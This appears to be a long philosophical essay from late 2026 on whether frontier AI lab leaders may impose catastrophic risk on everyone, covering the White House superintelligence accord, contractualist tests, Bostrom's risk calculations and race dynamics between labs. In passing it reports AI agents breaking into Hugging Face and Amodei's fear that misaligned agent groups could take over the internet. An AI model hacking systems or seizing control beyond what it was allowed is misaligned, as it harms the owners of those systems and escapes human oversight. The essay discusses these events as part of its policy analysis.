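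On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The court could address the labs' legal position, but if the nonprofits lose, the ruling may show only that these laws don't cover catastrophic risk, much as the rulings on Belge left the ethical questions open.

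### The White House accord

The nearest thing to official approval of the lab leaders' position is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The accord's title is less dramatic than it sounds, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

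Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It begins from the principle that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and has to earn the trust of its customers and the wider public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
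2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it commits the companies to the steps whether or not that happens. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the document creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four layers sets a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, or a limit on the danger it may impose.

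Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu also quotes his praise for the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who had argued for slowing frontier development, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a scornful Newsweek commentary said that morality was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms.

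Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, as the third layer requires, though Amodei and Altman had promised this separately. The accord remains voluntary, as were the government's two earlier steps that year. Goryachev (2026) explains in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that an executive order of 2 June led to a framework that lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release.

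Trump's phrase may be more accurate than Newsweek allowed. The executives made a public promise, and a promise can be morally binding even if no court would enforce it. On Valentini's view, the accord's standards could also gain moral force if enough people in the industry became firmly committed to them. Valentini adds that someone who drops a rule as soon as it becomes costly never really accepted it, so the industry's commitment will be tested when an audit threatens to delay a profitable model. But these are all duties. None of the four layers permits a company to do anything it wasn't already free to do, and the opening principle leaves responsibility with the company, so citing the accord would not help a leader defend a release that went badly wrong.

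### Whom a president can speak for

Suppose the accord had gone further, and Trump had written that the six companies could run whatever risks they thought necessary. American voters elected him, so he has a better claim to speak for them than any AI company's chief executive does. It wouldn't matter much that 67% of American adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, since presidents often make valid decisions that most people dislike.

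It would matter whether the president had the authority to make this decision. Valentini discusses President George W. Bush's order, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for surveillance of Americans' international communications without court warrants. A 1978 law prohibited this, and critics said that Bush needed Congress to change it. Valentini asks readers to assume that the surveillance was indispensable for averting serious attacks, but still treats it as wrongdoing because the president had exceeded his authority. Although no statute forbids a president to sign a voluntary pact, none gives him the power to accept a risk of mass death for 340 million people by signing one, and Congress was not a party to this pact.

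A law would do better. If Congress debated how much catastrophic risk was acceptable, set a limit and assigned someone to enforce it, even Americans who had opposed the law would have had a say in it, like Nagel's reluctant taxpayer. The companies say they want something like this. When the June order came out, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was suspicious of the motives behind such appeals. When a senator reacted with alarm to an Anthropic report on AI-powered hacking in 2025, LeCun told the senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. If LeCun was right, a law largely written by the labs would be a poor substitute for one a legislature had worked out itself.

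Even an excellent American law could accept the risk only on behalf of Americans. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a lawful Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada could decide how much smoke Canadians should put up with, but it had no authority to decide that for American farmers. Likewise, an American president has no authority to accept the risk of a catastrophe for people in Nigeria or Japan, who would face it along with Americans. Their own governments could accept a risk for them, perhaps by treaty, but none of those governments signed the accord.

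### "No one. Honestly, no one."

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on CBS in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg reports that he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that so few companies and people were making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation.

The admission is candid, but election is an odd test for Cooper to set, because voters can also authorise a role indirectly, through a chain of bodies that answer to them. Linda Keen was not elected either. The Canadian government appointed her under a law that defined her commission's purpose, and Parliament could overrule her, as it did. Lab leaders would not need to stand for election if a similar chain connected the public to their decisions about risk, whether through a licensing system, a treaty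 or something newer, such as a citizens' assembly.

Others think lab leaders need no authorisation. In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) says it is fine that no one elected Amodei. This view has a serious case behind it. Nobody elected Gutenberg or the Wright brothers. A free society lets people try things without asking permission, partly because majorities are bad at foreseeing which inventions will turn out well, and partly because established businesses would use any vote to keep newcomers out. Adam Thierer calls this principle "permissionless innovation" in his 2014 book of that name, and argues that people who want to restrict a new technology should have to show that it will do serious harm.

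The argument succeeds for most of what a lab leader does. Amodei needed nobody's vote to start a company, hire researchers or sell a chatbot, and a voter who finds chatbots annoying has no claim against him. The rich recluse could also do these things without wronging anyone. But everybody has the freedom to try things, including people who would like to go on living without taking part in the experiment. Thierer also accepts that precaution can be appropriate when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

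Cars are a harder case, because they endangered people who had never ridden in one, yet few now think that Henry Ford needed a mandate. But legislatures did decide how much danger motorists could impose. British law at first required a person to walk in front of a self-propelled vehicle. In 1896 Parliament dropped the requirement for light vehicles and set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour. Pedestrians who objected could appeal to their member of Parliament. Early cars also killed people a few at a time, so legislators could learn from the accidents and tighten the rules, whereas a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no legislators alive to do so.

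Even Robert Nozick, who wanted very little government, argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid an activity that puts them in serious danger, provided they compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a real disadvantage. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, they may owe that person help with the cost of taxis. On this view, outsiders could stop a lab from training its next model without showing that anyone had broken a promise to them. They might owe its leader some compensation, although having to run a slightly less advanced AI company is not much of a disadvantage.

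## Whether those exposed could accept the role on reflection

Few householders have voted on whether firefighters may break down a door to reach a fire in the next flat, but almost everyone who thought about it would agree that they may. Perhaps leading a frontier AI lab is a role of this kind. If the people in danger would accept the role on reflection, it would matter less that nobody has asked them.

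### What Hardimon wanted to explain

Michael Hardimon proposed the condition of reflective acceptability in "Role Obligations" (1994) to solve a problem about roles that people never choose. Nobody applies to be a sister the way a bus driver applies for a job. If a woman has duties simply because she is a sister, it seems that society can impose duties on anyone by assigning them a role. Hardimon argued that an unchosen role creates duties only if the person in it would accept it upon reflection. To accept it in this sense, she must step back and judge that people ought to occupy the role, meaning that it is in some sense meaningful, rational or good. Most sisters can accept their role in this way, but a woman born into slavery cannot accept hers, so it gives her no duties, whatever her owner thinks a good slave should do.

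Simmons objects that the moral force of such duties comes from outside the role. A sister may owe her brother help because she promised it, because he has always helped her, or because he is in trouble and she is the only person nearby. Simmons thinks the mere fact that an institution has assigned her a role adds nothing. Hardimon's condition gives this objection some support. If only good or rational roles bind people, their moral force seems to come from whatever makes them good or rational.

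Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, thinks that institutions sometimes create duties that nobody had before. A commanding officer knows the terrain and the plan, and her soldiers have to obey her, so she owes them special care even if the war is unjust. If she decides to stop fighting, she has to lead the soldiers to safety and explain herself, rather than just throw down her weapons and walk off. But Moreau thinks a demand is a moral obligation only if meeting it is consistent with respect for everyone's life as equally valuable.

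Neither philosopher offers much support to a lab leader who claims a permission. On Simmons's view, the leader has to find a reason outside the job that would justify endangering people. On Moreau's, power over people who know less and can't protect themselves creates duties towards them, and lab leaders have a great deal of that power.

### Whose judgement matters

Hardimon's condition concerns the person in the role, which makes sense for duties, because that person has to carry them out. But when the role is supposed to permit its holder to endanger outsiders, the outsiders bear the risk, so their judgement is the one that matters.

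People who write about roles pay so much attention to how the holder feels about them that this is easy to miss. Hardimon thought that accounts based on agreement alone overlooked identification, in which people treat the norms of a role as their own reasons. A judge who withdraws from a friend's trial will probably explain that she is a judge, without mentioning her contract. The legal philosopher Stefan Sciaraffa argues that identifying with a role gives people a weighty reason to do what it requires, because doing so brings meaning and self-determination into their lives. Stern (2013), in *‘My station and its duties’*, describes a bolder theory, on which an act is obligatory because the person's identity depends on it. He quotes Christine Korsgaard, its best-known defender, on the familiar remark "I couldn't live with myself if I did that".

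All of this concerns what people must do, or can't bring themselves to do. In the large Greek family Moreau's mother came from, a host had to serve the best of everything, even if the household then went short of food for days. She took pride in being a good Greek host, and that may help to explain why she was bound to feed her guests, but it wouldn't have permitted her to take the neighbours' chickens. Sanson may have identified completely with his office as executioner, but that gave the people he executed no reason to accept what he did. If a lab leader finds the work deeply meaningful and would choose it again after years of reflection, that shows only that the role is acceptable to one of the people it benefits.

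### A gain overall and a gain for each person

Applbaum offers a test that considers the role from the outsider's side. Anyone who harms others in a role must be able to give each of them reasons that person would accept if reasonable. Those harmed don't have to actually consent, and an unreasonable refusal doesn't count against the role, such as a man's objection to the fire service because he would rather let his neighbours burn than lose his front door.

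The test is much harder to pass than showing that total benefits exceed total harms. Suppose a town deepens its harbour. A hundred merchants gain $1,000 each, and a fisherman whose oyster bed lies in the channel loses $20,000. The town is $80,000 better off, but that gives the fisherman no reason to accept the loss. If each merchant pays him $250, he ends up $5,000 ahead and they still keep $750 apiece. With those payments, the project is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Applbaum thinks that people in adversarial professions, such as litigators and campaign strategists, constantly confuse a net gain with a Pareto improvement. They can often show that their work does more good than harm, but that is a weak justification compared with a benefit to everyone, which they can rarely show.

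Applbaum admits that this argument depends on a particular moral theory. If morality is only adding up benefits and burdens, nobody has a deep objection to an institution whose benefits equal its burdens. Applbaum starts from contractualism, the theory that right conduct is conduct we can justify to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), its most influential recent statement, T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He imagines a man called Jones, trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

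Contractualism doesn't forbid all harm to unwilling people. Applbaum thinks it may be permissible to violate someone if a rule against doing so would defeat its own purpose, or would leave some people worse off and nobody better off. Applbaum also finds some promise in the principle of fair play, which requires people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme to bear their share of its burdens. For example, a footballer who enjoys the game can't complain about a fair tackle. A lab leader could try the same argument on people who enjoy using AI, but it wouldn't apply to those who have never willingly taken anything from the labs. Even for enthusiastic users, being killed seems too great a burden to count as a fair share.

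### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

Contractualists disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will be harmed. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second has a 99.9% chance of protecting a child completely and a 0.1% chance of failing, in which case the child dies. Frick thinks we may choose the second, because it gives every child better prospects at the time of the injection. This is called the ex ante view. The ex post view instead compares how people actually fare. With the second vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and each of them would have a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Scanlon's book favoured something like the ex post view, and he later moved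 towards the ex ante view.

The choice matters greatly in the earlier example of a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people. If all eight billion people are equally exposed, each person's chance of dying is about one in 80 million, roughly the risk of driving a single mile in the United States. Almost any benefit could make up for that if we judge the release by people's prospects. Judging by results, however, requires the leader to justify the release to the people who would die, and their complaint is discounted only by the one-in-a-thousand chance that there will be any such people. Their complaint is therefore 80,000 times as heavy as one based on prospects, and two months' earlier access to a better model is a poor answer to it.

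I am wary of any test that makes the release so easy to justify. If the danger fell only on the residents of one city of 100,000, each of them would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death and could reasonably object. Spreading the same expected number of deaths across the planet makes each person's complaint tiny but saves no lives. If a lab made a thousand such releases, a disaster would be more likely than not, yet each person's chance of having died in one would still be only about one in 80,000.

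Contractualists who judge by results need to discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it. Otherwise a possible death would count in full however unlikely it was, and nobody could permissibly fly a plane over a village. For extinction, they then agree with their opponents, because the chance that somebody dies in the catastrophe is the same as the chance that any given person does.

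Frick also limits the appeal to prospects. If scientists could protect all million children by choosing one at random and killing that child in an experiment, every child would have better odds than with the second vaccine. Yet doing this seems monstrous. Frick argues that a plan has to be justifiable at every stage, and nobody could justify the last stage to the child who had been picked. Likewise, a lab leader who thought the odds were good when training began couldn't rely on those odds alone to justify continuing after bad test results.

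### How much risk would be worth taking?

Perhaps advanced AI would improve everyone's prospects, even those of people who want nothing to do with it. A simple sum shows how that could be true. Suppose someone can expect to live another L years without advanced AI. If AI goes well, new medicine gives them G extra years. If it goes badly, which has probability p, they die at once. Taking the gamble gives them (1 − p) × (L + G) years on average, and this is more than L only if

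p < G / (L + G).

For a gain of ten years of life, a small child with 75 years left should accept a risk of up to about 12%, someone with 40 years left up to 20%, and someone of about eighty with eight years left up to 56%. Older people should accept more risk for the same gain because they have fewer years to lose.

These limits assume that people care only about their average number of remaining years, which most don't. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although it leaves the average unchanged. He therefore counts each additional year slightly less than the one before. Applying this discount to the simple sum, by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74 (a value he takes from health economics), lowers all three limits. Reducing the gain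 from ten years to one lowers them much further.

| Years left | Highest acceptable risk for 10 extra years | The same, for a risk-averse person | Highest acceptable risk for 1 extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 12% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 20% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 56% | 45% | 11% |

If these three people were a child, a parent and a grandmother in one family, and the risk were 15%, the gamble would raise the total years they could expect to live from 123 to about 130. But the child's share would fall from 75 years to about 72, and the grandmother couldn't hand over some of her extra years as the merchants handed over their money. This net benefit fails Applbaum's test because the child has a good reason to refuse. If a gamble has to improve everyone's prospects, the acceptable risk is limited by what the people with the most to lose could accept.

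Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a ban that could last decades. On the simple sum, all three members of the family would accept a 10% risk for ten extra years, some narrowly and others easily. At 25%, the top of Amodei's range, only the grandmother would. These results depend heavily on the assumed gain of ten years, and nobody knows whether that assumption is right.

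Bostrom's guess is far higher. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average life of about 1,400 years. Against an average of 40 years left, the gamble raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%. The adjustment for risk aversion lowers that limit only to about 93%. If AI added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. He thinks the comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because a person who declines to play goes home safe, whereas 170,000 people already die every day.

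The argument is serious, and people who find the 97% absurd should say which assumption they reject. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its models don't imply a policy on their own, and Bostrom adds in the online discussion of the paper that this isn't the stance he would endorse all things considered. The argument leaves out several things that an outsider could reasonably care about.

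### What the sum leaves out

The calculation compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, but a leader can usually wait. Suppose the person with 40 years left faces a 20% risk, at which the gamble breaks even, and a year of safety work would halve that risk. Allowing for a one-in-forty chance of dying during that year, waiting raises their expected remaining life from 40 years to about 44. They could reasonably reject a principle that let the leader skip the extra work, even if they would accept the gamble when the alternative was no AI.

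Bostrom's more detailed models include delay, and their results are more cautious than the headline figure suggests. If the danger starts low, launching immediately is usually best. Otherwise it tends to be better to wait, mostly for less than ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety work is slow. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the most capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. He therefore often favours building them quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A leader who cited Bostrom in favour of speed and then deployed without a pause would be following only the part of his advice that suited them. The argument also doesn't apply to products that won't end death from old age, such as a somewhat better coding assistant.

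People would also gain unequally. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor generally have most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority should move faster. This challenges the assumption that caution favours the weak. But his argument depends on the benefits reaching them. Combination therapy transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, yet ten years later most of the Africans who needed it still weren't getting it. If a farmer in Malawi with 40 years left could expect one extra year from AI instead of ten, the acceptable risk would fall from 20% to 2.4%, but the farmer would still face the same danger.

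A lab leader who sincerely asks "Would I take this risk?" may accept a much higher risk than an outsider would, without making any mistake in the arithmetic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger gambles, a result its author calls worrying. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch may win unusual profits and glory.

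The sum also ignores everyone who hasn't been born yet. Bostrom leaves them out on purpose, and acknowledges his earlier finding that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future lives counted and the delays made extinction less likely. Contractualists have difficulty counting future people, because people who never exist can't complain about never existing. But living people can complain on their own behalf if they care whether humanity continues. The grandmother who could rationally accept a 56% risk for herself might refuse it because it could also kill her grandchildren. Bostrom suspects that such feelings roughly cancel out, since the young also want their grandparents to live. Perhaps they do within a family, but not for someone who hopes there will be people in the year 3000.

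Finally, some people would refuse on principle. A surgeon may not give a blood transfusion to a competent adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses it, even if the surgeon is certain that it offers the best chance of survival. Bostrom's heart patient also gets to decide. A lab that goes ahead with superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including those who refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He thinks the average person, if offered a life of a thousand years at a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030, would be more likely to find the offer crazy than to accept it.

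A defender of acceptance can answer that refusal also harms people. A woman with motor neurone disease and one year to live could rationally accept a 91% risk for ten extra years. Contractualists have to consider her complaint against delay, which is a matter of life and death, as well as the child's complaint against haste. But failing to save someone is usually different from killing someone else. If a hospital could develop her treatment only by exposing the children in the next ward to a deadly infection, she would have no right to the treatment, however good her odds. She does have a strong claim that researchers should pursue medical uses of AI that don't carry the same danger, and Bostrom thinks specialised systems might deliver some breakthroughs without the full risk.

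### Bad things and catastrophic ones

Sam Altman offered a popular version of the case for acceptance in October 2026. Asked on Politico's *Decoded* podcast how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was talking about scams, misuse and even major hacks. He thought that preventing all of them would mean shutting people out of a technology they would use for far more good than harm. But he said that the world should accept only "bounded" risks that people understand, not "the really catastrophic risk".

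The first part of this is reasonable enough. We accept telephones although swindlers use them, and most people a swindler might ring also want to be able to ring the doctor. A reasonable outsider could accept a principle that lets companies sell widely useful tools if they take proper care to prevent misuse and repair the damage they cause. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-generated imitation of her grandson's voice will still want to know whether the company took that care. Hugging Face could ask the same about the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and saying that the benefits justify the hacks would be a poor answer. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade. But that objection concerns actual authority, and people might still accept, on reflection, a trade that nobody authorised.

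The second part doesn't excuse a leader for risking catastrophe, because Altman's own distinction places catastrophe among the risks people shouldn't accept. A leader who agrees with him has to show that the lab's work doesn't carry such a risk, or that the lab has made it small enough to count as bounded.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of AI, took a firmer position when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He gave a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future and said that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that he supported efforts to make sure none ever can. He also thought that the benefits of advanced AI, though serious, didn't justify the danger of developing superintelligence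 with the current understanding of how to do it safely.

Carlsmith could say this and still take the job without contradicting himself, whether or not he chose well. His reason was that Anthropic probably does more good than harm and that he could help there. He acknowledged that employees who hold shares have a financial reason to decide against safety, and that the problem is greatest for the company's leaders, but he planned to accept shares himself for the time being. Believing that Anthropic does more good than harm can be a good reason to work there. But a permission to gamble with other people's lives has to be acceptable to those people, and Carlsmith never claimed that Anthropic's leaders had such a permission.

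## Whether competition between labs justifies what the role does not

Lab leaders rarely say that their position permits them to endanger people. When asked why they are building a technology they call dangerous, they more often answer that others would build it anyway and take less care. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that deciding not to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If this defence works, a leader may not need a role permission.

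### Two arguments that sound alike

Applbaum separates two claims that a campaign strategist might make after smearing an opponent. The first, which Applbaum calls "No Difference", is that somebody else would have done it anyway. The second is that somebody else would have done it "even more viciously". Applbaum calls this "Self-Defeat" because refusing to smear people would then lead to worse smears. Applbaum thinks No Difference may be true but justifies little. Self-Defeat would justify a great deal, but Applbaum thinks it isn't true of the professions that rely on it.

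No Difference justifies little. A pickpocket at a crowded station may be right that someone else would have stolen a tourist's wallet if he hadn't, but she can still demand it back from him. Similarly, a lab leader who proves that stopping would change nothing hasn't given the people in danger any reason to accept what the lab is doing. The leader also can no longer claim that the lab makes the world safer, because if it did, stopping would make the world less safe.

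Leaders can shift between No Difference and Self-Defeat without noticing. According to Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. This sounds like No Difference, but it begins a Self-Defeat argument if the new front-runner would be more reckless. If the new front-runner would be just as careful, it is hardly an argument for staying ahead.

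Self-Defeat is much stronger because it rests on the interests of the people in danger. If a lab's existence lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe, closing it would raise that chance even for outsiders who want it closed, so the leader can give them a reason for keeping it open that they could reasonably accept.

Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who would do the research with more zeal. Williams thought that George could reasonably refuse, and that utilitarianism was wrong to treat his deepest convictions as one more item to weigh. Even if George should take the job, his case differs from a frontier lab's, because he would fill the only vacancy and so keep the more zealous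 chemist out. If Anthropic trains a careful model, a careless company can still train its own. A careful lab can displace careless ones only in part, by hiring their researchers, winning their customers or changing how they behave.

George would also do good only by being less zealous than his replacement, so he would lose his reason for doing the work if he turned out to be brilliant at it.

### An argument that needs no office

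Self-Defeat is a lesser-evil argument, which holds that someone may do harm if that is the only way to prevent considerably more harm. Any passer-by may break a window to get a child out of a fire, for example. The rich recluse could also use the argument, just as Amodei could, provided the recluse's lab would lower the total danger as much.

A leader's position provides the means of reducing the danger, but the justification comes from the reduction. A defender could reply that the role makes a difference because ministers return a chief executive's calls and rivals copy an established company, which may well be true. Those advantages are like a doctor's knowledge when a passenger collapses on a plane. She can help because she knows what to do, and an unlicensed stranger with the same knowledge could help as well.

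### Twenty per cent without the lab

The argument from competition has to show that a lab's presence lowers the total risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this risk is 20% without a certain lab and 18% with it. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the lab saves 160 million lives on average, and the argument can proceed. But if the lab's presence also speeds up the race, so that the total risk becomes 21%, the lab causes 80 million more deaths on average and the argument fails.

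The table breaks each total into parts, in percentage points.

| | Lab speeds the race a little | Lab speeds the race a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the lab | 20 | 20 |
| Lab draws staff and customers from careless rivals | −3 | −3 |
| Rivals copy the lab's safety methods | −2 | −2 |
| Lab's own models may cause a catastrophe | +1 | +1 |
| Rivals build faster to keep up | +2 | +5 |
| Total risk | 18 | 21 |

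The lab is equally careful in both columns. A leader who says "our models are safer than anyone else's" may be right and still be in the second column. The argument fails if the last effect exceeds four points, and that effect is probably the hardest to measure.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), defends Anthropic with the right kind of argument, comparing the overall risk with what it would be if the company didn't exist. He describes how rivals come to copy good practices, which he calls a race to the top. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates it overall.

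In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over rivals to pause for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If CA23 is right, Anthropic will have sped up the race in exchange for a few weeks of extra safety work.

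### Who can estimate the difference

A lab's leader knows more than outsiders about its models and its unpublished safety work. But the leader can't observe a world in which the lab never existed, and is largely guessing about what rivals would have done there. If the leader's best estimate is that the lab lowers the risk by two points, and such estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of five points, there is about a one in three chance that the lab raises the risk.

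The leader also has a strong interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown might benefit the leading company, but a finding that Anthropic made the world more dangerous would leave it with no good reason to exist. Neither point shows that Amodei is insincere, but sincere people can still be biased when they have a stake in the answer, so it would be wise to have someone else judge the question.

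Interested parties are not always wrong, and critics of the labs have commitments of their own. But even honest and disinterested founders would face a further problem. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed that when several people can each take a step on their own, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for everybody. Suppose ten people are each considering whether to found a lab that would in fact raise the risk by one point. Each makes an independent, unbiased estimate of the change in risk, with a typical error of three points, and founds the lab if the estimate shows any reduction. Each person has a 37% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one of them does is 99%.

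Real founders talk to one another and read the same research, so their errors aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, people who thought another frontier lab would make things worse mostly didn't start one, so it's unsurprising that the people running the labs believe their own lab helps.

Outside evaluators solve only part of the problem. METR's staff can examine Anthropic's models and safety practices and learn something about the danger from the lab's own work. But that access gives them little evidence about how much faster OpenAI or a Chinese developer is working because Anthropic exists.

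### What the leaders said in September 2026

The lesser-evil argument also assumes that the others would carry on. In September 2026 several of them said that they would rather slow down.

In his first essay on the subject, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned systems might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

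He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has since given METR. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make models safe, and he said this did not mean halting training.

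Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In a longer statement, he said that pacing didn't mean stopping and warned against concentrating AI power among a few, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was right, even if the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. President Trump was less receptive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, The Times of Israel reports in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

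Although none of these replies is a promise to slow by any particular amount, they made it harder for each leader to cite the others as the reason for hurrying, because the others had now said in public that they were hurrying too.

### Whether the labs are trapped

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that lab employees signed in July, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

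A leader who cared only about reducing the total danger might face a different problem. Suppose there are two labs, A and B, and the total risk depends on which of them build:

| | B builds | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 18% | 20% |
| A stays out | 20% | 10% |

Each leader can truthfully say that leaving alone would raise the risk from 18% to 20%. If both left, it would fall to 10%. So each has a lesser-evil argument for staying while the other stays, but not for refusing an agreement that both leave. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma because each leader would want to keep the agreement as long as the other did. Leaders who also want profit or glory may face a prisoner's dilemma instead, and would then need someone to enforce the agreement.

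In both games, the argument for racing depends on the lack of an agreement, so a leader who relies on that argument has to try to get an agreement. In a commentary, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, objects that talk of winning and losing a race leaves out the option of agreeing to cancel it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland and Amodei disagree about China and about how long safety research will take, but both defend continued development by pointing to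 what would happen without it.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, rejects the idea that AI labs are racing reluctantly. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said that too many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. He thought these developers would be delighted if Anthropic left the race, and would find it easier to recruit people who wanted to win. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He compared himself to someone surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who doesn't "defect" against anyone by fighting back.

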